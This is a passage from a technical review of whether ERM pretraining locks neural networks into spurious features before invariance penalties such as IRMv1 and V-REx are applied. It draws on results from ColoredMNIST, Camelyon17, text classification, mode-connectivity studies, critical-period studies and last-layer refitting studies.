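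From random weights, all nine methods failed at every penalty weight. Pretraining helped, but the final accuracy depended on its length in an inconsistent way, and too much pretraining could cost more than 20 points. For six of the methods they also reported the best result from each kind of start, as test accuracy in per cent with the standard deviation over ten runs:

| Method | Random start | Best ERM start |
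|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 54.0 ± 2.4 | 68.9 ± 1.1 |
| V-REx | 53.1 ± 2.0 | 69.3 ± 0.7 |
| Fishr | 53.9 ± 1.5 | 69.2 ± 0.9 |
| Spectral decoupling | 49.8 ± 0.6 | 65.5 ± 1.1 |
| CLOvE | 43.9 ± 4.2 | 63.7 ± 2.5 |
| IGA | 51.8 ± 2.1 | 50.7 ± 4.2 |

ERM alone reached 27.3%, and an oracle network trained on images without colour reached 72.1%.

When training from random weights fails, test accuracy is mostly close to the 50% that guessing would give, as expected if the penalty kept the network from learning much at all. Reliance on colour would give about 10%. For IRMv1, the result matches the trap at zero output. For V-REx, it is surprising because the two-bit model has no such trap, but the network had to learn shape from pixels under a heavy penalty.

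From the best ERM start, IRMv1, V-REx and Fishr came within about three points of the oracle. These networks depended on colour at the start of the second stage and lost most of that dependence during it. ERM pretraining therefore does not always cause lock-in, at least when someone can choose the settings well.

Zhang and colleagues chose the settings by test accuracy. They had 125 combinations of penalty weight and stopping point to choose from for a random start, but 625 for an ERM start, because they also varied its pretraining length. They acknowledge that this gave the ERM starts an advantage. The larger search could explain a gain of one or two points, but is unlikely to explain a gain of 15.

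IGA gained nothing from pretraining, so moving the network away from zero is not enough for every penalty.

The 20-point losses after long pretraining are better evidence that training history matters, since they persisted with the best of five penalty weights. But they do not show that the colour weight had become harder to remove. In the two-bit model, the ERM weights soon settle, so further pretraining would make little difference, and a large loss must come from something the model leaves out. The network may have memorised enough images to weaken the penalty, or its representation of shape may have deteriorated.

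### Starting from the correct solution

A network that relies on colour at the end of training may have acquired that reliance during the second stage rather than kept it from ERM. This happened in Zhang and colleagues' control experiment, described earlier, where networks that used only shape drifted towards colour even at the largest penalty weights.

The six methods in that experiment were spectral decoupling, with a penalty weight of 1,000, and IRMv1, V-REx, Fishr, IGA and CLOvE, each with a weight of 100,000. Zhang and colleagues left out Fish, which had failed to learn the task, and RSC and LfF, whose accuracy dropped too quickly.

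Lock-in cannot explain this drift, because there was no ERM stage on coloured images. The cause must be in the second stage, either in the objective or in how training minimises it. As with IRMv1, the two-bit model does not predict the drift for V-REx, because the best colour weight at this penalty weight is again only about 0.001.

Each accuracy reported for an ERM start is the best over many stopping points. Because of the drift, the 68.9% for IRMv1 may be a temporary peak that longer training would have lost. If a study reported only the final epoch, the same run could look like lock-in, even though the network had largely stopped using colour before returning to it.

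Comparing runs that start from the ERM solution with runs that start from the correct solution, under the same penalty, would separate these explanations. If both approached the same accuracy, the objective or the optimiser would be responsible. A lasting gap would be evidence of lock-in. The published experiments do not allow this comparison, because the ERM runs used the best of five penalty weights and the correct-start runs used only the largest.

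### When longer pretraining helps

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of ERM epochs on ColoredMNIST, but they drew a more favourable conclusion about pretraining. They argue that longer pretraining improves the final accuracy because the network learns the stable feature better, so training with the penalty can make more use of it. Their theory of the first penalty step supports this.

A simulation of their two-layer network with the ColoredMNIST error rates agreed with their theorems both with and without pretraining. The simulation compared having an ERM stage with having none, so it cannot show whether a long stage is better than a moderate one.

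Chen and colleagues also report that the benefit is limited because, with longer training, ERM concentrates more on spurious features and even loses some others. Their evidence is heat maps showing which parts of an image affected the prediction, on a version of ColoredMNIST with the colour confined to a patch in one corner. They suggest simplicity bias as one possible reason. When they prepared ERM features for the original ColoredMNIST, they stopped training early to prevent overfitting.

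The two papers agree closely when each uses a suitable pretraining length. These are the test accuracies from ERM starts with all layers trainable:

| Method | Zhang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 68.9 | 67.3 |
| V-REx | 69.3 | 68.6 |
| Fishr | 69.2 | 69.4 |
| CLOvE | 63.7 | 58.7 |
| IGA | 50.7 | 51.2 |

Only CLOvE differs by much, and its accuracy in Chen and colleagues' runs had a standard deviation of 7.7 points.

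Most of the disagreement is therefore about what happens as pretraining continues. Chen and colleagues' argument applies while ERM is still improving the stable feature, and their theorems leave out memorisation because they assume a large sample and little noise. Zhang and colleagues' longest runs can extend past this period of improvement, so an early rise and a later fall are compatible.

The cause of the later fall is less clear. In the two-bit model, the shape weight falls far too little during ERM to account for it. Distinguishing forgetting from memorisation would require measuring, at each pretraining length, how well a new classifier can recover shape from the representation and how much of the penalty remains, but neither paper reports both.

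### Frozen and unfrozen ERM features

Freezing the representation after ERM means that the second stage can change only the final layer. Chen and colleagues compared this with the usual practice of training all the layers. They did so on the original ColoredMNIST and on Kamath and colleagues' altered version, in which shape is the better predictor. These are the test accuracies in per cent; IRMX combines the penalties of IRMv1 and V-REx:

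| Method | Original, unfrozen | Original, frozen | Altered, unfrozen | Altered, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1 | 12.4 | 73.1 | 73.8 |
| IRMv1 | 67.3 | 59.8 | 76.9 | 73.8 |
| V-REx | 68.6 | 66.0 | 83.5 | 81.2 |
| IRMX | 67.0 | 64.1 | 81.6 | 76.0 |
| Fishr | 69.4 | 67.7 | 77.3 | 82.2 |
| CLOvE | 58.7 | 65.8 | 75.7 | 74.7 |
| IGA | 51.2 | 62.4 | 74.2 | 73.7 |
| Trained without colour | 72.0 | 72.0 | 86.6 | 86.6 |

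On the original data, IRMv1 did 7.5 points better when it could change the representation than when it used frozen ERM features. Fishr reached 67.7% and V-REx 66.0% with those frozen features, so the features can support a much better classifier than the one IRMv1 found. Much of IRMv1's shortfall must therefore come from how it fits the final layer rather than from missing information about shape.

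Unfreezing the features also raised the best accuracy only slightly, from 67.7% to 69.4%. This fits Chen and colleagues' view that invariance penalties mostly reuse the features ERM has learned and rarely add new ones.

Changing the representation can also hurt performance. IGA did 11 points worse when all the layers could change, which suggests that its penalty damaged useful features. CLOvE did 7 points worse, but its frozen result deserves less weight because the reported standard deviation is zero, which would be unusual for independent runs.

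In the altered version, the choice of penalty affected the result. With all layers trainable, V-REx beat IRMv1 by 6.6 points, although both started from ERM. V-REx was expected to do better because the IRMv1 penalty has an additional zero on these data. ERM scored 73.1%, well below the 90% of the two-bit model. A real network recognises some digits poorly, and colour can decide its answer for those digits.

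### Camelyon17 with ERM starts

Results on ColoredMNIST may not carry over to natural images. Camelyon17 is part of WILDS, a collection of datasets with naturally occurring differences between training and test data. It contains microscope images of tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to decide whether the centre of an image contains a tumour. Three hospitals supply the 302,436 training images, one supplies the test images, and the fifth can be used to choose hyperparameters.

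Zhang and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121, a standard image network, with five random seeds. They used validation images to choose among 0, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 iterations of ERM pretraining, but did not report accuracy at each length. The range was also too short to test the harm from long pretraining, since 10,000 iterations with batches of 32 is only slightly more than one pass through the training data.

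Chen and colleagues also used ERM starts on Camelyon17, without varying their length. The table gives test accuracy in per cent with the standard deviation over runs:

| Method after ERM | Zhang and colleagues, tuned on training hospitals | Zhang and colleagues, tuned on another hospital | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6 ± 9.8 | 70.2 ± 8.7 | 74.3 ± 6.0 |
| IRMv1 | 68.6 ± 6.8 | 68.5 ± 6.2 | 75.7 ± 7.4 |
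| V-REx | 69.1 ± 8.1 | 69.1 ± 13.2 | 71.6 ± 7.9 |
| CLOvE | 71.7 ± 10.2 | 69.0 ± 12.1 | – |
| GroupDRO | – | – | 76.1 ± 6.5 |
| IRMX | – | – | 73.5 ± 9.3 |

Variation between seeds is much larger than the differences between methods. In the first column, IRMv1 is 2.0 points ahead of ERM, but with five independent runs of each, the standard error of that difference is about 5.3 points. Reducing the standard error to one point would take roughly 140 runs of each method. The order of the methods also changes between columns, with V-REx ahead of ERM in the first and behind it in the other two.

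Freezing the ERM features did not help. When tuned on the training hospitals, IRMv1, V-REx and CLOvE all scored 69.6 ± 10.5. Three different penalties are unlikely to give identical scores unless they produce nearly the same classifier, so they probably had little effect on the final layer. When the features were trainable, accuracy varied erratically with the penalty weight, so a single tuned result is hard to interpret.

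Camelyon17 has no labelled spurious feature comparable to colour in ColoredMNIST, so accuracy alone cannot show whether a network kept a feature it learned during ERM or learned a different one in the second stage. These experiments are not evidence for or against lock-in.

Chen and colleagues found a much clearer effect on CivilComments, a WILDS dataset for detecting toxic online comments. After ERM pretraining, accuracy on the worst-performing group was 55.5% with further ERM, 68.8% with IRMv1 and 69.0% with V-REx, with standard deviations below two points. GroupDRO reached 69.5%, so the gain is not specific to invariance penalties. On the other four WILDS datasets, IRMv1 and V-REx differed from ERM by at most 1.3 points.

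### Text classification without an ERM stage

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, report large gains for IRMv1 without a separate ERM stage. They use DistilBERT, a language model pretrained on general text, to turn each document into 768 numbers. They keep DistilBERT frozen and train only a linear layer on top of it.

DistilBERT's general pretraining did not teach it to predict the task's labels from the spurious features. Grunenwald and colleagues do not use or vary ERM pretraining. They also do not describe a penalty schedule or state the linear layer's initial weights.

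They created spurious features in three ways. In the first, the label determines a neutral word, such as "moon" or "sun", which they insert throughout the text. In the second, a hidden variable influences both the label and the inserted word (confounding). The third changes no text: it selects documents so that the label correlates with a property such as length. In each case the strength of the correlation differs between two training environments, and the relation reverses at test. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three seeds, for ERM and then IRMv1:

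| Source of the spurious feature | Amazon book reviews | AG News | IMDB genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7 → 67.2 | 41.7 → 79.8 | 14.7 → 72.8 |
| Hidden variable | 50.1 → 63.8 | 24.4 → 69.9 | 62.2 → 69.1 |
| Selection | 54.4 → 72.1 | 75.6 → 83.6 | 20.9 → 70.1 |

On data similar to the training data, IRMv1 scored between 71.6% and 88.1%, so the classifiers did not collapse to a constant output. This is consistent with the failures on ColoredMNIST when training started from random weights. Grunenwald and colleagues used a penalty weight of 100, a tenth of the smallest weight Zhang and colleagues tried for IRMv1. Their linear layer also received features from a trained language model, whereas the ColoredMNIST networks had to learn their features under the penalty.

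The results for the hidden variable need more caution. In Grunenwald and colleagues' search over penalty weights, which averaged results over different strengths of the spurious correlation, ERM beat IRMv1 at every penalty weight in all 12 settings with a hidden variable. On AG News, for example, ERM scored between 78% and 88% in the search, compared with 24.4% in the main results. Grunenwald and colleagues nevertheless describe IRMv1 as consistently better and do not explain the difference. They also chose the penalty weight by OOD accuracy.

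A test on biographies used a correlation already present in the data, between gender and profession. The classifier had to distinguish two professions, one more common among men and the other among women. Gender matched the profession's majority in 99% of biographies in one training environment, 80% in the other, and none at test. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions rose from 43.4% with ERM to 78.8% with IRMv1. For attorneys and paralegals, however, it rose only from 8.4% to 47.1%, about what guessing would give. A classifier that stops relying on gender will still do no better than guessing if it cannot tell the professions apart by other features.

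Another test used film reviews with actors' names inserted, one usually in positive reviews and the other in negative ones. IRMv1 with a penalty weight of 100 raised accuracy on reviews with a misleading name from 57.4% to 67.1%, but lowered it on unaltered reviews from 75.9% to 71.6%. For positive reviews, inserting the misleading name increased accuracy by five points. A heavier penalty can thus reverse a model's dependence on a spurious feature, and averaging over both classes partly hides the reversal.

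Grunenwald and colleagues' setup would allow a simple test of lock-in by training IRMv1 once from the ERM solution and once from small weights. Because the features are fixed, ERM cannot fail to learn them and the second stage cannot damage them, so the test would isolate the effect of the linear layer's starting weights. They did not report such a comparison.

They also summarise earlier work by Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. IRM gave limited benefits when the environments were naturally occurring genres of text, but did better when they were designed to differ in how common a known bias was. This finding concerns the choice of environments, so it is not evidence for or against an effect of the starting weights.

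### Differences between environments and the limits of learning

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, studied how much the environments must differ for a learner to find the stable features. They tested ERM and IRM on a version of ColoredMNIST, celebrity faces (CelebA) and the Waterbirds photographs. They did not vary pretraining, and they do not report the initial weights or a penalty schedule. They trained a preliminary ERM network, but used it only to measure how much the correlations between its features and the label change across environments.

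These are accuracies on the worst-performing group, in per cent:

| Dataset | ERM, low diversity | IRM, low diversity | ERM, high diversity | IRM, high diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST variant | 54 | 61 | 76 | 84 |
| CelebA | 76 | 82 | 89 | 90 |
| Waterbirds | 68 | 74 | 84 | 86 |

Both ERM and IRM improved with diversity, and the gap between low and high diversity was larger than the gap between the two methods. But for CelebA and Waterbirds, the high-diversity setting also had a weaker spurious correlation, which alone would help ERM. In the low-diversity version of ColoredMNIST, colour had the same relation to the label in every environment, so IRM could not use the environments to identify colour as spurious. IRM still beat ERM by seven points there, so the penalty must have helped in some other way. The overall accuracies on this variant, up to 92% for ERM, are not comparable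 with those on the standard task.

Reliance on colour also decreased gradually during IRM training. In the most diverse setting, worst-group accuracy rose from 71% at epoch 5 to 82.5% at epoch 15, but only to 84% by epoch 29, when training accuracy was 99.3%. Stopping at epoch 5 would have made IRM look less effective at reducing this reliance than it was with further training.

The theory behind these experiments concerns data in which environments differ only in how the label shifts the spurious features. If there are $d$ features in total, of which $k$ dimensions are stable, the number of examples needed per environment grows as

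$$n^*\propto\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal E|\,\gamma^2},$$

where $|\mathcal E|$ is the number of environments and $\gamma$ measures how much they differ. Halving the difference between environments therefore quadruples the amount of data required. The result assumes that every spurious direction varies between environments, which takes at least $d-k+1$ environments. That is the same threshold as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem.

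Even with enough data, finding the stable features may take too much computation. Zhou, Li and colleagues constructed a case with a single stable direction that an exhaustive search can find from a moderate number of examples. They proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably find it, provided that a related problem, recovering a hidden sparse pattern, is as hard as they assume. This result covers ERM followed by a penalty if the total training time is polynomial, so changing the length of pretraining would not help in that case.

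The construction adds one spurious feature, which is easy to detect because its correlation with the label changes. Even after that feature is removed, it is still hard to find the stable direction among the other features, so the difficulty does not come from lock-in.

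## Why later training often stays close to the first solution

Few experiments vary the starting point of invariance training, so it also helps to consider broader evidence on how far a trained network moves when its data or loss changes.

### Small steps from trained weights

Gradient descent changes a network's weights in small steps. A large network has many more weights than it needs to fit its data, so weights that suit a new dataset usually exist near the old ones, and gradient descent reaches these before more distant solutions. In a linear model with more weights than examples, gradient descent on the squared loss ends at the perfect fit nearest to its starting point, because its steps never change the weights in directions orthogonal to all the new examples.

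In the two-bit model, a spurious feature can survive a second training stage because its weight receives no gradient. Suppose the second stage starts from the ERM solution and uses images without colour, so that $x_2=0$. The colour weight then has no effect on the loss, so it stays at 0.598 while the shape weight rises from 0.291 to 0.5. When colour returns, the output still follows it, and test accuracy is still 10%. With logistic loss, the shape weight is already optimal for colourless images, so the second stage changes nothing.

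An invariance penalty uses the coloured images, so it gives the colour weight a small gradient. If the code divides the loss by $\lambda$, as the original ColoredMNIST code does, the gradient at the ERM solution is about 110 times smaller than at the start of ERM. Plain gradient descent with an unchanged learning rate would therefore begin the second stage very slowly. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight, offset much of this difference.

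### Linear mode connectivity

One way to test whether two trained networks lie in the same low-loss region is to average their weights in different proportions. Two sets of weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, have linear mode connectivity if the loss does not rise on the straight line between them:

$$L\big((1-t)\theta_1+t\theta_2\big)\le(1-t)L(\theta_1)+tL(\theta_2)\quad\text{for } 0\le t\le1.$$

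A rise above this level is a barrier. Barriers are common between separately trained networks, because hidden units in the same position usually compute different things, and averaging their weights gives a unit that computes neither. The two-bit model cannot have barriers because its risk is convex. There is no barrier even between the ERM solution and the stable one, which use different features, so the absence of a barrier does not prove that two models use the same features.

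Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured how early in training a network settles into one region. They trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different random order of the data. They then measured the error along the straight line between the two finished networks' weights. When they made the copies at the very start, the error rose to the level of guessing, except for a small network on MNIST, where it barely rose. The rise disappeared when they made the copies after 3% of training for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and after 20% for a ResNet-50 on the much larger ImageNet.

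Frankle and colleagues trained both copies on the same data with the same loss, and compared them with each other, not with their shared starting point. A new objective could move both copies far in the same direction without creating a barrier between them.

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) took a network trained on ImageNet and trained it further (fine-tuned it) on a different task, using drawings, other photographs or chest X-rays. Two networks fine-tuned from the same weights had no barrier between them, but two networks trained from random weights did, even when both started from the same random weights. The fine-tuned networks also stayed fairly close to where they began. On clipart, they ended at a distance of 157 from the ImageNet weights and 178 from each other, while two networks trained from random weights ended 822 apart.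 The contrast was much weaker on chest X-rays, where the fine-tuned networks ended 200 apart and the networks trained from random weights ended 255 apart.

A network's features can change even when its weights stay close to where they started. On the chest X-rays, Neyshabur and colleagues measured the similarity between features before and after fine-tuning, with 1 meaning identical. It was 0.62 in the first layer and 0.05 in the last group of layers. A network's reliance on a spurious feature therefore has to be measured directly.

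### Fine-tuning a network that relies on an artificial cue

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) made that measurement in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*. They trained a ResNet-18 on 47,500 CIFAR-10 images, 60% to 90% of which had a small box added in a position that depended on the class. The box was the spurious feature, or cue. They then fine-tuned the network on 2,500 other images without boxes.

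Four tests separated the box from the photograph. The test images had no box, the correct box, a box in a random position, or the correct box on a randomly chosen photograph. In the last test, the right answer is the class that the box indicates, so a network that ignores the box scores about 10%. These are the accuracies in per cent when 80% of the original training images had boxes:

| Training | No box | Correct box | Random box | Random photograph |
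|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 71.3 | 97.7 | 37.6 | 63.6 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.001 | 69.9 | 98.4 | 15.7 | 90.9 |
| From random weights, clean images only | 47.5 | 47.4 | 47.5 | 9.7 |

The network fine-tuned at the medium learning rate, 0.01, still depended on the box, even though it was 24 points more accurate on clean images than a network trained only on clean images. Misleading boxes reduced its accuracy from 71.3% to 37.6%, and it scored 63.6% when shown only the box. The network fine-tuned at the smaller rate depended on the box even more. Retraining only the final layer did not remove the dependence either.

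This is only indirect evidence of lock-in, because ordinary fine-tuning on clean data is not an invariance penalty. As in the two-bit calculation, the loss on images without boxes depends little on how the network responds to a box, whereas an invariance penalty uses images that contain the spurious feature.

In a separate experiment, Lubana and colleagues fine-tuned networks for 100 epochs on the original CIFAR-10 images, which had no added boxes. At small and medium learning rates, the networks remained linearly connected to their starting points on images with boxes, and they still relied on the boxes.

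Fine-tuning with a large learning rate was an exception. It produced a barrier between the old and new weights, and the network stopped relying on the box. But with only 2,500 clean images, a large rate often gave poor accuracy on clean photographs because it made fine-tuning almost equivalent to training from scratch.

The other exception was a box that predicted the label perfectly in the first stage. In that case, the network had learned nothing useful about the photographs, so it had to learn new features to classify clean images, and its reliance on the box disappeared even at a small learning rate. CIFAR-10 showed signs of a more gradual version of this effect. After fine-tuning at the medium rate, accuracy from the box alone was 83.4% when 60% of the original images had boxes, but 46.6% when 90% did. The other two datasets in the study did not show a steady decline.

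A partly learned stable feature can make a network rely on the spurious cue for longer during clean fine-tuning, because the network has little error left to correct. With an invariance penalty, the same partial learning can help, as in Chen and colleagues' result on the first penalty step.

Lubana and colleagues found curved paths of low loss between networks that use the box and networks that ignore it, but no straight ones, even after reordering the hidden units of one network to match the other's. So a path to the better solution exists, but training in small steps on clean data may not follow it.

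They conjecture that two networks with a barrier between them must rely on different features. For networks with one hidden layer, they prove a version of the converse, that two networks cannot be linearly connected if they fit the data perfectly using features of different complexity. The converse is more useful for studying lock-in, because it implies that a network still linearly connected to its starting point cannot have replaced a simple spurious feature with a more complex stable one. But the proof assumes that both features predict the label perfectly, which neither shape nor colour does on ColoredMNIST.

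### Connectivity-based fine-tuning

Lubana and colleagues then designed a method that deliberately moves the network out of its old region. Connectivity-based fine-tuning minimises

$$L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)+\mathbb E_t\Big|1-L_{\text{cue}}\big((1-t)\theta+t\theta_C\big)\Big|+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\big\lVert\bar h_k^{\text{cue}}-\bar h_k^{\text{clean}}\big\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on clean images. The second is the barrier term, where $\theta_C$ denotes the weights before fine-tuning and $t$ is a random number between 0 and 1. It is smallest when the loss on images with the cue equals 1 at points between the old and new weights. That loss is low throughout the old region, so the new weights must lie outside it. The target of 1 keeps the optimiser from raising the loss without limit.

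The third term is the invariance term. For each of the $K$ classes, it penalises the difference between the last hidden layer's average output, $\bar h_k$, on images with the cue and on clean images. It does not require the same photograph with and without a box.

The researchers also removed each term in turn. The other two datasets were CIFAR-100, where the colour and position of a box together indicate one of 100 classes, and Dominoes, where the cue is a picture of clothing attached to a CIFAR-10 photograph. These are the accuracies in per cent when 80% of the original training images had the cue:

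| Method | CIFAR-10, random cue | CIFAR-10, random photograph | CIFAR-100, random cue | CIFAR-100, random photograph | Dominoes, random cue | Dominoes, random photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, rate 0.01 | 37.6 | 63.6 | 11.4 | 90.5 | 41.7 | 61.3 |
| Invariance term only | 66.3 | 23.5 | 11.3 | 95.1 | 63.5 | 30.1 |
| Barrier term only | 68.1 | 9.7 | 23.5 | 36.7 | 22.2 | 6.9 |
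| Both terms | 69.5 | 9.7 | 23.0 | 27.9 | 65.9 | 11.9 |

On CIFAR-10, the full method almost eliminated reliance on the box. Its accuracy was 69.5% with a random box, close to its 70.0% on clean images, and 9.7% when only the box was informative, which is about what guessing would give. On CIFAR-100 the method was only partly successful, since the box alone still gave 27.9% accuracy, compared with 1% for guessing.

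The row with only the invariance term is the closest to adding a penalty after ERM. On CIFAR-10 and Dominoes, the term removed much of the reliance on the cue without a barrier term to push the weights away. On CIFAR-100, it did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. The term uses more information than IRMv1 or V-REx because it compares images with and without the cue, while those methods compare only environments in which the cue's reliability differs.

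Moving to a different region does not by itself remove a network's dependence on the cue. With only the barrier term, the Dominoes network scored 71.3% without the cue but 20.1% with a correct cue, because it had learned to avoid the class that the cue indicated.

### Critical periods and warm starts

Even without a spurious feature, early training can limit what a network learns later. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, trained networks on blurred CIFAR-10 images and then on sharp ones for 160 epochs. If the blur lasted longer than about 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was up to three times as high as without it, and further training did not repair the damage. They use the term "critical period" for the early phase when such a defect has lasting effects.

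The damage depended on the defect in the first-stage data. Networks recovered quickly after training first on upside-down images or permuted labels. Replacing the images with random noise did less harm than blurring them, perhaps because the network learns to rely on coarse detail when trained on blurred images but learns nothing about images from noise.

ERM on ColoredMNIST may have an effect similar to the blur experiment, even though it leaves the shapes sharp, if the network relies on colour and never develops good shape detectors. If the network does develop them but gives them too little weight, permuted labels are the closer comparison, and the network should be able to recover.

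Critical periods can occur even without nonlinear units. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) describes them in multilayer linear networks with separate pathways for competing inputs. Early defects in one pathway affected how the network learned all features, and the effect was stronger in deeper networks. The two-bit model has only one layer, so it may underestimate how much the starting point matters.

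A first stage of training can reduce a network's final accuracy on new images even if its data are representative. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained a ResNet-18 on half of CIFAR-10 and then on all of it. This warm-started network reached 74.4% accuracy on new images, compared with 78.0% for a network trained on all the data from random weights. On CIFAR-100 the accuracies were 35.0% and 41.4%. Training accuracy was equally high with both methods. Even a few epochs on half the data were enough to cause some loss of accuracy on new images. Logistic regression, which has a convex loss function, lost at most 0.9 percentage points from warm-starting.

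This reduced ability to learn from later data is a form of plasticity loss. Ash and Adams could reverse it by changing the learning rate and batch size, but the successful runs took about as long as training from scratch. The final weights in those runs had little correlation with the starting weights, so the networks seem to have recovered by losing what they had learned in the first stage. In invariance training, the same process could also remove the features learned during ERM pretraining.

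A gentler remedy, called shrink and perturb, multiplies every weight by a factor below 1 and adds a little noise before the next stage of training. It closed the accuracy gap while keeping much of the saving in training time. In a ReLU network without bias terms or batch normalisation, shrinking alone makes predictions less confident but doesn't change any classification.

Lower confidence would also restore some of the penalty signal that a perfect fit removes. In a three-layer network of this kind, multiplying all the weights by 0.6 reduces a margin of 10 to about 2.2, which raises the squared derivative in IRMv1 from 0.0000002 to about 0.05. But this doesn't change how much the network relies on colour relative to shape.

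*Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) is the closest parallel to a delayed invariance penalty. They varied when they switched on weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. With weight decay from the beginning, a ResNet-18 had a test error of about 5% on CIFAR-10. Delaying it by 50 epochs raised the error to about 7%, even though both runs ended with the same objective.

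After weight decay began, the network's weights changed noticeably, but the solution it moved to was no better on new images. Data augmentation, which adds shifted and mirrored copies of the images, depended much less on timing, so the effect of a delay varies with the type of regularisation. Weight decay works best from the start, unlike the invariance penalties on ColoredMNIST.

### The learning rate

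Part of this apparent irreversibility comes from the learning-rate schedule. Many of these experiments reduced the rate by 3% per epoch. An initial rate of 0.1 then falls to about 0.0014 after 140 epochs, so the network takes much smaller steps by the time the data improve.

In *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, Pawlak (2025) repeated the blur and warm-start experiments with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but reset the learning rate at the start of the second stage. Resetting it to 0.1 removed the accuracy gap from the warm start and most of the gap from the blur. Higher restart rates gave better results, and restarting below the scheduled rate widened the gap.

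The learning-rate schedule is only part of the explanation, because Achille and colleagues also found a critical period with a fixed learning rate. Pawlak found that corrupting images from only some classes early in training left errors concentrated in those classes, and concluded that changing the learning rate helps less in this case. A model can therefore have good average accuracy after a restart but still perform poorly on part of the data.

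Large learning rates can also reduce reliance on spurious features during a single stage of training. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, used a version of ColoredMNIST in which shape determines the label exactly and colour is misleading in 2.5% of training images. They trained each network at a constant rate until it fitted every example, then tested it on images where colour and label were unrelated. Across rates from 0.001 to 0.25, a ResNet-18's accuracy ranged from 68.3% to 91.5%, and higher rates generally did better. The accuracy of a simpler, fully connected network ranged only from 72.7% to 76.1%.

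Their explanation starts with a network that has learned colour first. A large learning rate quickly increases the size of its outputs, which makes it confidently wrong on images with misleading colours. Suppose the network follows colour with the same margin on every image. At a margin of 2, the misleading images account for 30% of the total loss, although they are only 2.5% of the data. At a margin of 5, they account for 95%. Training then concentrates on these images. In Barsbey and colleagues' experiments, accuracy was strongly correlated with the misleading images' peak share of the loss during training.

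The original ColoredMNIST is less favourable to this mechanism, because label noise also makes shape misleading on a quarter of the images with misleading colours.

The high learning rate also mattered mainly at the start of training. When Barsbey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, a rate of 0.1 for about the first 1,000 steps, followed by 0.001, gave almost the full benefit. This supports using a high learning rate early in ERM pretraining. They did not test whether raising the rate later, when an invariance penalty begins, would remove a spurious feature the network had already learned.

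## Whether the ERM representation already contains the stable feature

A network that predicts from colour may still compute shape. If so, only the weights of the final layer are at fault, and those are the easiest in the network to replace. This is the strongest argument against the idea that the representation is locked in, and a good deal of evidence supports it.

### Refitting the final layer

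Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether the ERM representation already contains the stable feature, using a method they call deep feature reweighting. They trained a network with ERM on biased data, discarded its final layer and froze the rest. They then fitted a new final layer by logistic regression on a small held-out dataset with equal numbers of examples for each combination of label and spurious feature, so that the two were unrelated.

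In the two-bit model, the representation supplies shape and colour, and the final layer holds the weights $a$ and $b$. Refitting the final layer on balanced data, where colour is uncorrelated with the label, moves the weights from $(0.291,\,0.598)$ to the stable solution, $(0.5,\,0)$. This works only because shape and colour reach the final layer separately. If the representation were a single unit that computed $0.291x_1+0.598x_2$, a new final layer could only rescale it, and the output would still depend on colour.

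The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The networks had general pretraining on photographs or text before ERM. GroupDRO minimises the loss in the worst group, which requires a group label for every training example.

| Dataset and task | Spurious feature | ERM | ERM, refitted | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, type of bird | Background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA, blond hair | Gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
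| MultiNLI, relation between two sentences | Negation words | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments, toxicity | Mention of a demographic group | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

Refitting brought ERM close to GroupDRO or slightly above it on all four datasets. It also lowered average accuracy by 0.7 to 4.9 points on data with the same mix of groups as the training set, where the spurious feature is useful.

Another experiment removed the spurious feature, the background, from the test images without changing the network. When every bird in the training data had a matching background, worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% on birds against plain grey. A network trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5%. ERM had therefore produced a network that could recognise the birds, even though training never penalised it for relying on the background.

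Kirichenko and colleagues also revisited the stacked images that Shah and colleagues had used to demonstrate simplicity bias. The spurious feature was a simple digit in the top half, and the stable feature was a harder digit, an item of clothing or a vehicle in the bottom half. When the top digit matched the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0% before refitting. Refitting recovered high accuracy for the harder digits and the clothing, but not for the vehicles. When the top digit matched the label in 99% or 95% of images, refitting came close to the best possible accuracy on all three. The stable feature was missing only when it was much harder to learn and the training data had no counterexamples. This fits the XOR model, in which the stable signal stays suppressed for most of training when counterexamples are rare.

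Refitting the final layer did much less to change the bias toward texture over shape in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. On images where texture and shape conflict, the network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

### ERM features and group-robust features

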